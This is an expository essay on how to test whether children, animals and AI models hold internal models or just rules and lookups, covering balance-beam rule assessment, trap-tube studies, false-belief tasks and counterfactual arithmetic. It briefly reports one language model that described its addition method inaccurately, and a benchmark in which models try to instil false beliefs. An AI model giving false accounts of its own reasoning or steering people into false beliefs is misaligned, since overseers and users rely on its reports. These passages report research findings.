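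The machine would give a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, including questions she never asks. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all the replies.

The obvious reply is that such a machine could not exist. Block takes up an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

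(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

This is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe, which physicists usually put at around 10⁸⁰. Block points out that the machine needs only a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of possibilities then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences and falls to 10⁷⁵⁰. Even if every particle stored one conversation, there would be too few particles to hold the tree by the judge's sixth sentence.

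Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. His target was a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But someone testing an actual system wants to know whether that system could be a lookup table, and on that question the size argument is very strong. A system that replies sensibly for an hour to a judge who can type anything isn't looking up whole conversations.

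The argument does not rule out a table for a benchmark, because the correct answers to 10,000 four-option multiple-choice questions take up only 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. Block's table is impossible because the judge could have asked so many different questions, so the argument applies only if the system's builders could not have known which ones she would ask. A benchmark with new, secret items comes closer to meeting this condition, as long as the items are varied. If they resemble older ones, a table of old answers and a way of matching similar questions may be enough to answer many of them.

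Ruling out a complete table also leaves other ways to succeed without an internal model. Block himself suggests a hybrid that combines a small tree with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which used about 200 lines of code to imitate a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table in the argument must be exhaustive and not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That is a fair demand of a philosophical argument, but a tester still has to worry about tricks. A system too small to store every answer must exploit some regularity in the task, and it could get most answers right with a heuristic, such as adding weight and distance on the balance beam.

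### What a finite test would have to contain

A finite test can meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem. The proof needs only a limited set of goals for each transition, and Nayebi notes that the total grows as the number of actions times the square of the number of states times the number of tries. With 20 states, 5 actions and ten tries, that is on the order of 20,000 goals, and some benchmarks are at least that large.

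In the theorem, each transition has its own series of goals, and the best first action changes at a point in the series that depends on that transition's probability. Benchmark designers rarely choose items this way, and many items require a single answer with no later steps. The failure rate, which compares the agent with the best possible one, is also hard to measure when nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do. And as Nayebi says, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states that the goals never test.

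Suppose a test did meet all the conditions. An agent can place weights on a balance beam, release the beam and start again. It succeeds at long sequences of goals, such as making the beam tip left and then balance. A given arrangement of weights always has the same result, so each transition probability is 0 or 1 and the theorem's bound on the error is zero. The agent's policy must therefore encode the results of all 625 arrangements.

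The theorem holds for any policy, including a lookup table. The robot at the door could have eleven stored instructions that tell it to press red for k = 0, 1 and 2 and green for k = 3 to 10. An observer would recover 0.3 from these as easily as from a robot that estimated how often the door opens and worked out the odds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that even policies can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world, and in that sense the eleven instructions do contain one. But the robot with the stored instructions has no representation of how often the door opens, so it can't be using one to choose a button.

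Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. The size argument makes a pure table implausible when the goals are numerous and varied enough, but it doesn't show what the agent has instead. On the beam, where a table needs only 625 entries, an observer would recover the same model from an agent that looked up each result as from one that multiplied weight by distance.

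## Choosing test items on which rival strategies disagree

Strategies that make mistakes are easier to tell apart than strategies that are always right, because they fail on different items. The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler based his rule assessment method on this fact, in studies published in 1976 and 1981. He listed the rules children might follow, worked out how each would answer every type of problem, and gave children problems on which the rules disagreed.

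### Four rules and six types of problem

A child who follows Rule I looks only at the weights and expects the beam to balance when they are equal. Rule II is the weight-first rule that scored 90 out of 100 in the opening example. Under Rule III, she always considers both weight and distance but doesn't know how to combine them, so she guesses when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Under Rule IV, she compares the torques.

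Siegler used three simple types of problem and three with a conflict. In a balance problem the two sides are identical, in a weight problem only the weights differ, and in a distance problem only the distances from the fulcrum differ. In a conflict problem, one side has more weight and the other has its weight farther from the fulcrum. The heavier side goes down in a conflict-weight problem, the side with the greater distance goes down in a conflict-distance problem, and the two sides balance in a conflict-balance problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each rule produces on each type, assuming a guess is right one time in three.

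| Problem type | Example (left, right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 on peg 2, 3 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 on peg 2, 2 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 on peg 4, 3 on peg 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 5 on peg 2, 2 on peg 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 on peg 2, 2 on peg 5 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
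| Conflict-balance | 4 on peg 1, 2 on peg 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Expected total out of 24 (four of each type) | | 12 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Rules II and III have the same expected total, so a score of 16 can't show which of them a child follows, but her errors can. Under Rule II, all eight errors would be on conflict-distance and conflict-balance problems, where she would always choose the heavier side. Under Rule III, they would be spread across all three conflict types. Which wrong answer she gives also matters. A child who follows Rule I gets every distance problem wrong by predicting balance, but later studies found a few children who instead predicted that the side with the *smaller* distance would go down.

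*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes Siegler's 1981 study. Children of several ages and some young adults judged 24 problems, four of each type. The beam stayed locked, so nobody could learn from the outcomes. Siegler compared each person's answers with the predictions of four rules and accepted a rule if 20 of the 24 answers (about 83%) fitted it. About 90% of the children fitted one of the rules. Children up to about seven usually followed Rule I, while university students followed Rule III or IV, and many of the students had no explicit knowledge of torque. The torque rule is hard to discover but easy to use. In 1976, Siegler taught it to three ten-year-olds, who could then apply it.

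The conflict-weight row shows why the youngest children in the 1976 study, which tested ages five to seventeen, did better than the oldest on these problems. Rule I always gives the right answer because the heavier side goes down, whereas a teenager who follows Rule III knows that distance matters but has to guess. Anyone who tested only conflict-weight problems would conclude that children get worse at balance beams with age.

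Siegler found that the same four rules described children's answers in other tasks that require multiplication. But a child who followed Rule III in one task might follow Rule I in another. A rule assessment therefore applies only to the task tested and doesn't measure the child's general stage of development.

### Rules that were not on the list

*The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined the criticisms that the method ignores other rules people use and that its multiple-choice format misrepresents their level of thinking.

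A test can misclassify a child if the rule she uses is missing from the tester's list of candidates, as the addition rule shows. A child who adds weight and distance on each side and picks the larger sum is right on 573 of the 625 possible arrangements. All 52 failures are among the 200 arrangements in which weight and distance conflict. If a tester drew Siegler's 12 conflict problems at random from these 200, four of each type, the child would get about nine of them right. She would also get all 12 simple problems right, for a total of about 21 out of 24, and Siegler's criterion would usually class her as following Rule IV.

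*The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) splits each conflict type in two, according to whether adding weight and distance on each side gives the right answer. Addition solves the conflict-balance problem with three weights on peg 2 against two on peg 3, since the sums are both 5 and the torques are both 6. It fails on the conflict-balance problem with four weights on peg 1 against two on peg 2, since the torques are both 4 but the sums are 5 and 4.

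Hofman and colleagues also object that Siegler's method includes no model of measurement error, so it cannot test statistically whether the listed rules are the right ones. Their alternative, latent class analysis, assumes that the children belong to an unknown number of groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer to each item. The analysis estimates these probabilities for different numbers of groups and picks the number that fits the answers best, with a penalty for every extra parameter. The investigator brings in rules only afterwards, by checking whether each group's answers match one.

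The team applied this to the written answers of 779 children from Jansen and van der Maas (2002), *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task*. Sorting the children into nine groups fitted the answers best. Three groups matched Siegler's Rules I, II and IV. Three more followed rules he had not listed: the addition rule, a preference for distance over weight, and the belief that the side with the smaller distance goes down. The last three gave such variable answers that the team could not tie them to any clear rule. Siegler was therefore right that many children follow rules, but his list was incomplete.

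The results were different in an online game, where children had 20 seconds for each problem, saw at once whether they were right, and won or lost points. Among the 566 children who answered all the selected problems, the best-fitting analysis found four groups, none of which matched Rule I, II or IV. Children were also right more often when the two torques differed more, which shouldn't happen if they were applying a rule that depends only on the type of problem. The players had far more practice than the children who took the written test, and fewer of them were teenagers, so it's unclear whether the time limit, feedback, practice or age explains the different results. But an investigator can't assume that a child who follows a rule in one setting will follow it in another.

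The game results are closer to a rival theory, on which children don't apply rules in steps but weigh both quantities together. Hofman and colleagues express it as a sum,

θ = αΔw + (1 − α)Δd,

where Δw is the difference in weight between the sides, Δd is the difference in distance, and α is the importance the child gives to weight. She predicts that the beam will tip if θ is far enough from zero, and otherwise that it will balance.

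Several of the rules correspond to particular values of this one number, α. If α is 1, the child ignores distance, as in Rule I. If α is 1/2, she follows the addition rule. If α is 5/6, weight counts five times as much as distance, as in the very small network described earlier, and she follows Rule II. A child whose α fell gradually would therefore seem to jump from one rule to another.

On the written test, the children's values of α formed a large peak at 1, made up of the 36% who responded only to weight, and a broad group around 1/2. If children differed only by degree, the values should have formed a single hump. In the game, only about 4% of children were at 1. Hofman and colleagues conclude that a full account needs both distinct rules and gradual differences.

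### A network that fits the rules without storing them

In the late 1980s, James McClelland trained a small neural network on the beam to see whether stages like Siegler's could come from gradual learning alone. The network, which McClelland and Jenkins describe, has 20 inputs, one for each possible number of weights and one for each possible peg on each side. The inputs don't encode that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Two units in the middle layer receive only the weights, two others receive only the distances, and all four feed two outputs, one for each side. If one output exceeds the other by more than a third, the network's answer is that side. Otherwise, it is "balance".

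The training set contained all 625 arrangements, but those with equal distances appeared five times each in two runs and ten times each in two others. This repetition represented the assumption that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance. After every 100 training examples, the network took a 24-item test based on Siegler's.

The network's answers at first followed no rule, then Rule I, then briefly Rule II, and then Rule III, with periods of Rule IV. After the initial period, its answers met Siegler's criteria for one of the rules on 85% of the tests, compared with about 90% for children. But the network contained no list of rules and no steps for carrying them out.

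The apparent stages arise because training adjusts each connection in proportion to its effect on the error. While the connections from the middle layer to the outputs are weak, changes to the connections before them have little effect, so learning is slow. As either set grows stronger, adjustments to the other become larger, and learning speeds up. Learning speeds up first for weight, which varies more often in the training set, and later for distance. The connections for distance were already becoming organised while the answers still followed Rule I, so a test of behaviour would have missed the start of the change.

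McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that the result depends on two assumptions, the extra experience with weight and the separate units for weight and distance. Without them, the stages disappear or become much less clear. The network's pattern of errors also differed from children's, because it sometimes favoured one side of the beam and was too accurate on conflict-balance problems in the Rule III period. Jansen and van der Maas published data in 2001 that posed another challenge, showing signs of a sudden jump between Rules I and II. Schapiro reproduced these signs in an honours thesis by adding random variation to the network and letting it adjust to its own answers during the test.

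The network shows that a good fit to a rule is evidence about which answers a system gives, but much weaker evidence about how it produces them. Even a perfect Rule IV record would not prove that a system multiplies weight by distance, because adding their logarithms ranks the two sides in the same order. The network doesn't rule out that children have rules, and McClelland and Jenkins themselves suggest that some adults may use the torque rule explicitly.

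### When children who succeed begin to fail

*If You Want to Get Ahead, Get a Theory* (1974), by Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder, describes a stage in which children lose an earlier ability to balance blocks. The children tried to balance blocks on a narrow support. Some blocks were symmetrical, and others were heavier at one end, so they balanced away from the middle.

*Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources* summarises the stages that later research has built on. Children under six generally balance both symmetrical and asymmetrical blocks by trial and error, with no clear reasoning. At around six, they place the geometric centre of every block on the support, which works only for the symmetrical ones. At seven or eight, they begin to consider how the weight is distributed and can balance both kinds again.

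A test with only symmetrical blocks would show no difference between the three groups. Uneven blocks reveal the six-year-olds' theory, but the youngest and oldest children still get the same score. A tester could tell these two groups apart by asking each child to mark the balance point before touching the block, which rules out trial and error.

In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), Karmiloff-Smith gave a general account of such changes, which she called representational redescription. A child first learns a procedure that works, such as one for balancing a block, but what she knows exists only as part of that procedure, and she can't use it for anything else. Once she succeeds reliably, she forms a second, simpler representation of what she has been doing, for example that things balance in the middle. This representation leaves out details the procedure handled, so she makes new errors, and she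 may hold on to the idea even when a block keeps falling. She may be unable to put the idea into words at first, but later she can inspect and report what she knows. On this account, the change begins after success, whereas most theories of learning attribute change to failure.

The block results are good evidence that the six-year-olds were applying the centre rule, because all their failures follow from it, whereas a child who had become careless would drop some blocks of each kind. The results are weaker evidence about where the rule came from. Many objects that children handle are symmetrical, so a child could learn the rule directly from them without redescribing any procedure of her own.

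Karmiloff-Smith also drew on similar declines in children's language, but these have rival explanations. McClelland and Jenkins describe young children who correctly understand "The man was bitten by the dog" because dogs usually do the biting. Somewhat older children assume the first noun is the one that acts and get it wrong, and later they get it right again. McClelland and Jenkins argue that a network that only reduces its errors may go through a similar sequence, so a temporary decline can't show that a child has redescribed her own knowledge. Karmiloff-Smith's account is distinctive in claiming that reportable knowledge comes after mastery, and a tester can check that only by scoring what children say separately from what they do.

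### Scoring the rule and the answer separately in AI systems

Beger and colleagues tested three AI models on 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They classified each stated rule by whether it captured the intended concept, fit all the demonstrations in some other way, or failed to fit them. When given the puzzles as text, OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of them, compared with 73% for people.

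o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule on at most 55% of the puzzles. The figure for people is between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the rules that the team couldn't classify were the intended ones. People were clearly less likely than o3 to get the grid right with an unintended rule, but it is less certain that they found the intended rule more often overall.

About 27% of the right answers from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4. When stating their rules, people more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

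Classifying the rules required judgement. When four annotators independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85%. The models' inconsistency was a bigger problem. When the team ran the same puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe how a model tends to answer, not a fixed strategy for any one puzzle.

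A model may also not have used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. This is reasonable evidence that the model used the stated rule, but another rule could produce the same grid, so a match on one grid can't show which rule the model used.

More test grids per puzzle would help. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. They tested eight recent open-weight reasoning models and two models trained on the generated puzzles. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

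If a model either knew a puzzle's rule and solved all its grids or solved none of them, solving 63% of the grids would mean completing 63% of the puzzles. If its successes were spread at random, it would complete only about 1%. The actual result lies between the two, so success on one grid is some evidence of success on the puzzle's other grids but far from a guarantee. Failing one of a puzzle's ten grids doesn't prove that a model lacked the rule. A model that always had the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in 20 would complete only 60% of the puzzles. The study left out the leading commercial models, so its figures may not apply to them.

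Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They call a failure to use a correctly defined concept a "potemkin". Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

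| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because the team doubled the error rate, so that a model guessing yes or no would get 1.

They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate conversation, to judge what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so in fewer than 2%. A rule assessment would work poorly on GPT-4o here because the method assumes that a system has some consistent rule, even if the rule is wrong.

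One objection is that a definition is too easy a test, even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by also requiring several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. Another objection is that people who know the definitions might also fail the tasks. The team pointed to a set of mistakes that, in their view, no one who understood the concept would make, but error rates from people on the same tasks would have been stronger evidence. A wrong answer can also have causes other than misunderstanding, since a model could have the right concept of a haiku and still miscount the syllables. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates can't be carried over to current ones.

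These models could often explain tasks they couldn't do, whereas children, in Karmiloff-Smith's account, can do things before they can explain them. A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model can do the task, and a correct answer is poor evidence that it would give the intended explanation.

### Writing the items, and what can go wrong

A tester who wants to apply Siegler's method to a new task can proceed as follows.

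1. Write down the rule that the system is supposed to follow and every rival that could explain its score so far, including rules suggested by its errors in a pilot test.
2. Work out what each rule would answer on every possible item, or on a large sample.
3. Keep the items on which the rules disagree, and prefer those on which each rule gives a different wrong answer.
4. Decide how many answers must fit a rule before anyone accepts it, and then run the test.
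5. Ask for the system's rule separately, and check it on new items where it disagrees with the rule that best fits the answers.

The simplest way for such a test to fail is to include too few critical items. The torque rule and the addition rule give different answers on only 52 of the 625 beam arrangements, so a random test of 24 items would contain about two of them. Even four may not be enough. If the pass mark is three out of four, a system that guesses among the three answers passes one time in nine. With 12 critical items and a pass mark of nine, the guessing system passes about four times in a thousand, while a system that compares torques but gets one item in ten wrong still passes 97% of the time.

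More items don't help against a rival strategy that nobody listed. Suppose a system adds weight and distance on each side and picks the larger sum, but if the sums are equal, it picks the side where the two numbers are closer together. One weight on peg 4 and two weights on peg 3 both give 5, and the system correctly picks the second. This rule gets 613 of the 625 arrangements right, including 40 of the 52 that defeat plain addition. On a test of 12 items drawn from those 52, it would average just over nine right, so it would often pass. Only 12 arrangements separate it from the torque rule, and a tester who hadn't thought of it would have no reason to choose them. All its errors would fall on those 12, such as one weight on peg 5 against two weights on peg 3. A tester who looks at the errors of systems that passed may be able to work out the rule and write a second test for it.

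The rule a system says it follows can suggest rival strategies that the tester missed, but the system may not be using that rule. When asked how it had added two numbers, one language model described the carrying method taught in schools, although its internal computation worked differently. Both methods give the right sum, so correct answers alone could not have shown that the description was false.

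## Changing the problem to see what carries over

When two strategies give the same answer to every item, an investigator can still tell them apart by changing the task. A transfer test uses a changed version of the task on which rival explanations of the original success predict different results. The tester can change the task's surface while keeping its governing variables, or do the reverse.

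A tester could change the surface details of the balance-beam problem by describing a seesaw, with children of different weights sitting at marked distances from the middle. Weight and distance would still decide the answer. The tester could also keep the beam but say that every weight on the left is now twice as heavy. With one weight on peg 5 on the left and three on peg 2 on the right, the right side goes down in the original problem (5 against 6), but the left side goes down after the change (10 against 6).

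| Explanation of the original score | Seesaw described in words | Same beam, left weights doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Fails, unless it can match the new items to old ones | Repeats the old answers |
| Misleading cue | Fails if the cue is gone | Follows the cue |
| Weight-first rule | Makes the same errors as before | Uses the new weights but still neglects distance |
| Internal model of the torques | Succeeds | Succeeds |

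The seesaw can't expose the weight-first rule, because the rule is equally accurate wherever weight and distance decide the answer. Doubling the weights can expose both the rule and memorised answers, but only on items where doubling changes the correct answer. The correct answer stays the same for 444 of the 625 arrangements, so a system that repeated its old answers would still score 71% on the full set. The tester should choose from the other 181.

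### Pushing food past a trap

The best-known transfer tests for animals use a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the middle and a small container, the trap, beneath it. Food lies in the tube to one side of the hole. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it inserts the stick at the wrong end, the food drops into the trap.

*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) describes four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials each with a tube that had a trap, three still performed at chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded on 95% of its last 60 trials.

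Rb might have understood that food falls through holes, or it might have learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the food. As long as the hole was in the middle, both explanations predicted the same choice. When the researchers turned the tube upside down, the trap was above the food and harmless, but Rb still avoided it. They also moved the hole off centre, so that pushing from the farther end could send the food into the trap. Rb solved only 20% of these problems. Guessing would have solved about half, so this is good evidence that Rb was choosing the end farther from the food.

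The result for chimpanzees was less clear. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees*, reported that two of five learned the task. Both also did well with the hole off centre, and the researchers concluded that neither was using the distance rule. But one of the two made its only mistake on its first attempt at this version, so it could have used the distance rule, lost the food and then learned another rule.

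Reaux and Povinelli tested four more chimpanzees, and only one, Megan, learned to avoid the trap. With the tube upside down, she still inserted the stick at the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials. They concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked. Povinelli argued from this and many other experiments that chimpanzees learn which events go together but don't reason about unobservable causes such as gravity.

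Adult humans behave much as Megan did. Ten university students pushed sweets out of similar tubes and avoided the trap every time it could catch the sweet. When the trap was harmless and the sweet lay nearer one end, they still pushed from the farther end, giving the sweet the shortest way out, on 36 of 40 trials. In another experiment, 19 students saw drawings of a table with two rakes and a hole on one side that could not catch the reward. Depending on the drawing, 15 or 16 of them chose the rake on the side without the hole, and the same number wrote that this made losing the reward less likely.

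Martin-Ordas and Call (2009) set out the objection in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* and credit it to Silva, Page and Silva. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so doing so doesn't show that it fails to understand traps. An animal that stops avoiding the trap may just see the inverted tube as a new problem. The objection removes the evidence against Megan but doesn't show that she understood. It doesn't affect the result with Rb's off-centre hole, because there the monkey lost food by following the distance rule.

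Martin-Ordas and Call tried to improve the control by changing only the hole. Their fake trap looked the same as the real one and hung in the same place, but the tube above it was solid. They concluded that four of eight apes that had already solved the tube task relied on functional features such as the hole. The other four apes' behavior is harder to interpret, because an ape loses nothing by avoiding this fake trap either.

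### Making the old habit costly

Amanda Seed and three colleagues avoided this problem in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks* (2006). They gave eight rooks, birds of the crow family, a tube containing food, two traps and a stick already in place, so that a bird only had to pull the stick one way or the other. One trap had a black disc at the bottom and caught the food. The other trap was harmless. In one version it had a disc at the top, so the food slid across, and in another it had no disc, so the food fell out below, within the bird's reach. Seven rooks learned to solve one version and then solved the other immediately. However, they could have done this by avoiding any trap with a disc at the bottom.

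The next two tests used only the two harmless traps. In one, stoppers closed both ends of the tube, so the bird had to pull the food away from the disc and let it drop through the open trap. In the other, the tube rested on a shelf that kept the food from dropping out, so the bird had to pull it across the disc to the end. A bird that always approached the disc, or always avoided it, would pass one test and fail the other.

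Six of the seven rooks performed at chance on both tests, which had 20 trials each. The seventh solved both, probably not by luck, because a bird that guessed would get at least 15 out of 20 right on both tests less than once in 2,000 tries. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, report a similar result for eight chimpanzees that moved the food with their fingers. All eight learned the original task, and one passed both of the harder tests. The failures are harder to interpret because, as Martin-Ordas and Call point out, new parts such as the stoppers may themselves disturb an animal's performance.

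Seed and colleagues have another reason to doubt that apes only learn visual cues. They gave six chimpanzees and six bonobos a choice between two strings with food attached, one of them broken in the middle. Eight of the 12 learned to pull the intact string. The team then hid the middle of the strings under a lid and stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top to show which was which. No ape solved this version in 100 trials, although the cue looked almost the same. An animal that only associated a gap with the absence of food should have learned both versions. But the lid may have made the cue harder to connect with the food, which would also handicap an animal that learns by association.

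New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, so they seemed good candidates for understanding traps. In *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008) found that three of six crows learned to solve a two-trap tube. The three still succeeded after the team removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole. When the tube was upside down, they no longer favoured either end. They also solved a task that looks quite different from the tube, in which they had to avoid pulling food into a hole in a table. Eight crows that had never used the tube failed the table task, so an inborn dislike of holes probably doesn't explain the three crows' success.

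But the same three crows failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base that would trap the food. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, concludes that they had learned how food moves along surfaces. He sees no evidence that they reason about gravity, but adds that it is too early to say they can't. Whether the crows have "a model of the trap" depends on which variable the claim is about. They seem to represent whether there is a hole in the food's path, but not whether the food would end up somewhere they could reach it.

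Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to the whole approach. Researchers assume that a new task is similar enough to earlier ones for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that only higher-order reasoning could solve it, but Povinelli and Henley argue that nobody has a principled way of finding such a task. The rook experiment depends less on this assumption than most, because the disc stays the same and only the correct response changes. Even so, an animal might have learned about blocked openings elsewhere, and no transfer test can rule that out unless the tester knows the animal's history.

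### False beliefs in children and language models

Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they test whether a child can keep track of what other people believe, an ability they call theory of mind. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test in 1983. A boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child being tested has to say where the boy will look when he comes back. A child who considers only where the chocolate is will name the new cupboard, while one who keeps track of what the boy has seen will name the old one. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), children develop this ability between the ages of four and six.

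Michal Kosinski gave stories of this kind to language models and concluded in early 2023 that the best of them did about as well as nine-year-olds. In a version of the study published in 2024, with forty newly written tasks and stricter controls, he concluded that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. A model is unlikely to have memorised the exact text of new stories, but it could still have learned how such stories usually end, since a character nearly always misses something and is then mistaken.

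Tomer Ullman tested this possibility in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) by keeping Kosinski's stories and changing what the characters could know. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and the model answered that she did. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

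Unlike the upside-down tube, the transparent bag makes the old answer wrong. We would expect a system to change its answer if it keeps track of what the woman can see, but not if it follows the usual pattern of such stories. Ullman argued that failures on problems like this one should count for more than a high average score. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model's correct answers depend on what the characters can see. But a careless human reader might also overlook "transparent", so it would help to know how often people make the same mistake.

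Newer models cope much better with such changes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including DeepSeek's R1. They failed completely on only two types of alteration. On one of these, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that a character would be wrong about where a flower was because he didn't know it had moved. The paper argues that the difference from the classic story is trivial only to someone who pictures the scene, so the error needn't come from a misleading pattern in the training data. But a model that relied on such a pattern would make the same mistake, so we can't tell from Claude's written reasoning which explanation is right.

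Other researchers now ask models to use beliefs as well as report them. *EnactToM* (2026) gives agents tasks in a simulated environment that depend on what other agents know. Several models did much better on direct questions about beliefs than on the tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model must act to give someone else a particular belief, which may be false. Older models did worse when that belief was about another person's belief rather than about the world, but newer models did no worse. All of them did better on goals that involved no beliefs.

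Keeping the questions and the actions separate is useful because a model that answers correctly but acts badly may represent the belief but be unable to plan around it. If the model also fails the questions, there is more reason to doubt that it represents the belief.

### Arithmetic in base nine

Researchers can also alter a rule that was common in a model's training data. In base ten, 45 + 37 is 82. In base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine, the answer is 83. A model that has learned what adding means should be able to adjust, while one that has stored common sums will answer 82.

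Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used changes like this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They called the altered tasks counterfactual because the model has to answer as if a familiar rule were different. In another task, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether an opening was legal. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), they compared GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on 11 tasks under the usual and the altered conditions. The models had some abstract ability to solve the tasks, but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well.

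As the numbers in the sums got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in other bases, which suggests that familiarity helped. But models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the altered ones, which shouldn't happen if they were only reciting. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. One exception to the pattern was a spatial task on which GPT-4 was the most accurate model under the usual conditions but lost the most accuracy when they changed, while PaLM-2 started lower and lost the least.

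The choice of items matters here too. If no column of a sum reaches nine, the answer has the same digits in base nine and base ten. This is true of about 24% of sums of two two-digit numbers in base nine, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base ten would still get nearly a quarter of them right and the rest wrong.

The models in that comparison are now more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Surface changes still lowered accuracy in 2026, as results on the reworded MMLU questions showed, but those questions kept the same rules and answers, so they don't test how a current model would handle a changed rule.

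Changing the numbers in a word problem is a weaker test than changing the rule. Suppose a model has often seen a problem about a baker who sells 12 loaves at £3 each. If the tester changes the numbers to 17 loaves at £4 each, a memorised answer of £36 fails, but a habit of multiplying the two numbers still works. The tester can expose that habit with a nearly identical problem in which the baker sells 17 loaves for £4 altogether, so that multiplying gives the wrong total.

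### When a failure is not a missing model

A system can have the right model and still fail the test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics, to comparisons of humans and machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge under particular conditions. A person who understands place value will make mistakes adding four-digit numbers in base nine in her head, but those mistakes do not show that she only recites sums in base ten.

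The trap experiments show how large such effects can be. In Povinelli's trap-table task, a chimpanzee chooses between two rakes already in position, one of which will pull food into a hole. Seed and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees performed at chance over their first ten trials with this arrangement. When they had a single rake and could decide where to put it, 80% chose the correct side on the first trial, although the hole was the same. Apes also learned the tube task faster when the tube was wide enough for them to pull the food towards them, which nine out of ten preferred to pushing it away.

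A tester can reduce this problem by checking the task's other demands separately. Before asking a model to add in base nine, the tester can ask what number comes after 18 (20). Wu and colleagues included checks of this kind. If the model gets this wrong, it may not have understood the instruction, and its failure on the sums is not evidence about how it adds. In the popcorn story, the tester can ask whether the woman can see into the bag. If the model says yes but still answers that she expects chocolate, overlooking the word "transparent" doesn't fully explain its error. Comparisons between systems also need similar conditions. If people may use pencil and paper, a model should have room to write out its steps.

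### When a success is not a model

A system can also pass a transfer test without the internal model, most simply by having seen the changed version before. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer language model may have learned from them, or from discussions of them, that people can see into transparent bags. Animals can learn during the test itself, so their first few trials are more informative than their average over the whole test.

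A model might also have a heuristic broad enough to cover the change. It could follow the usual pattern of false-belief stories when the container is opaque and give the actual contents when it is transparent. This would solve both versions of the popcorn story without tracking what the woman can see.

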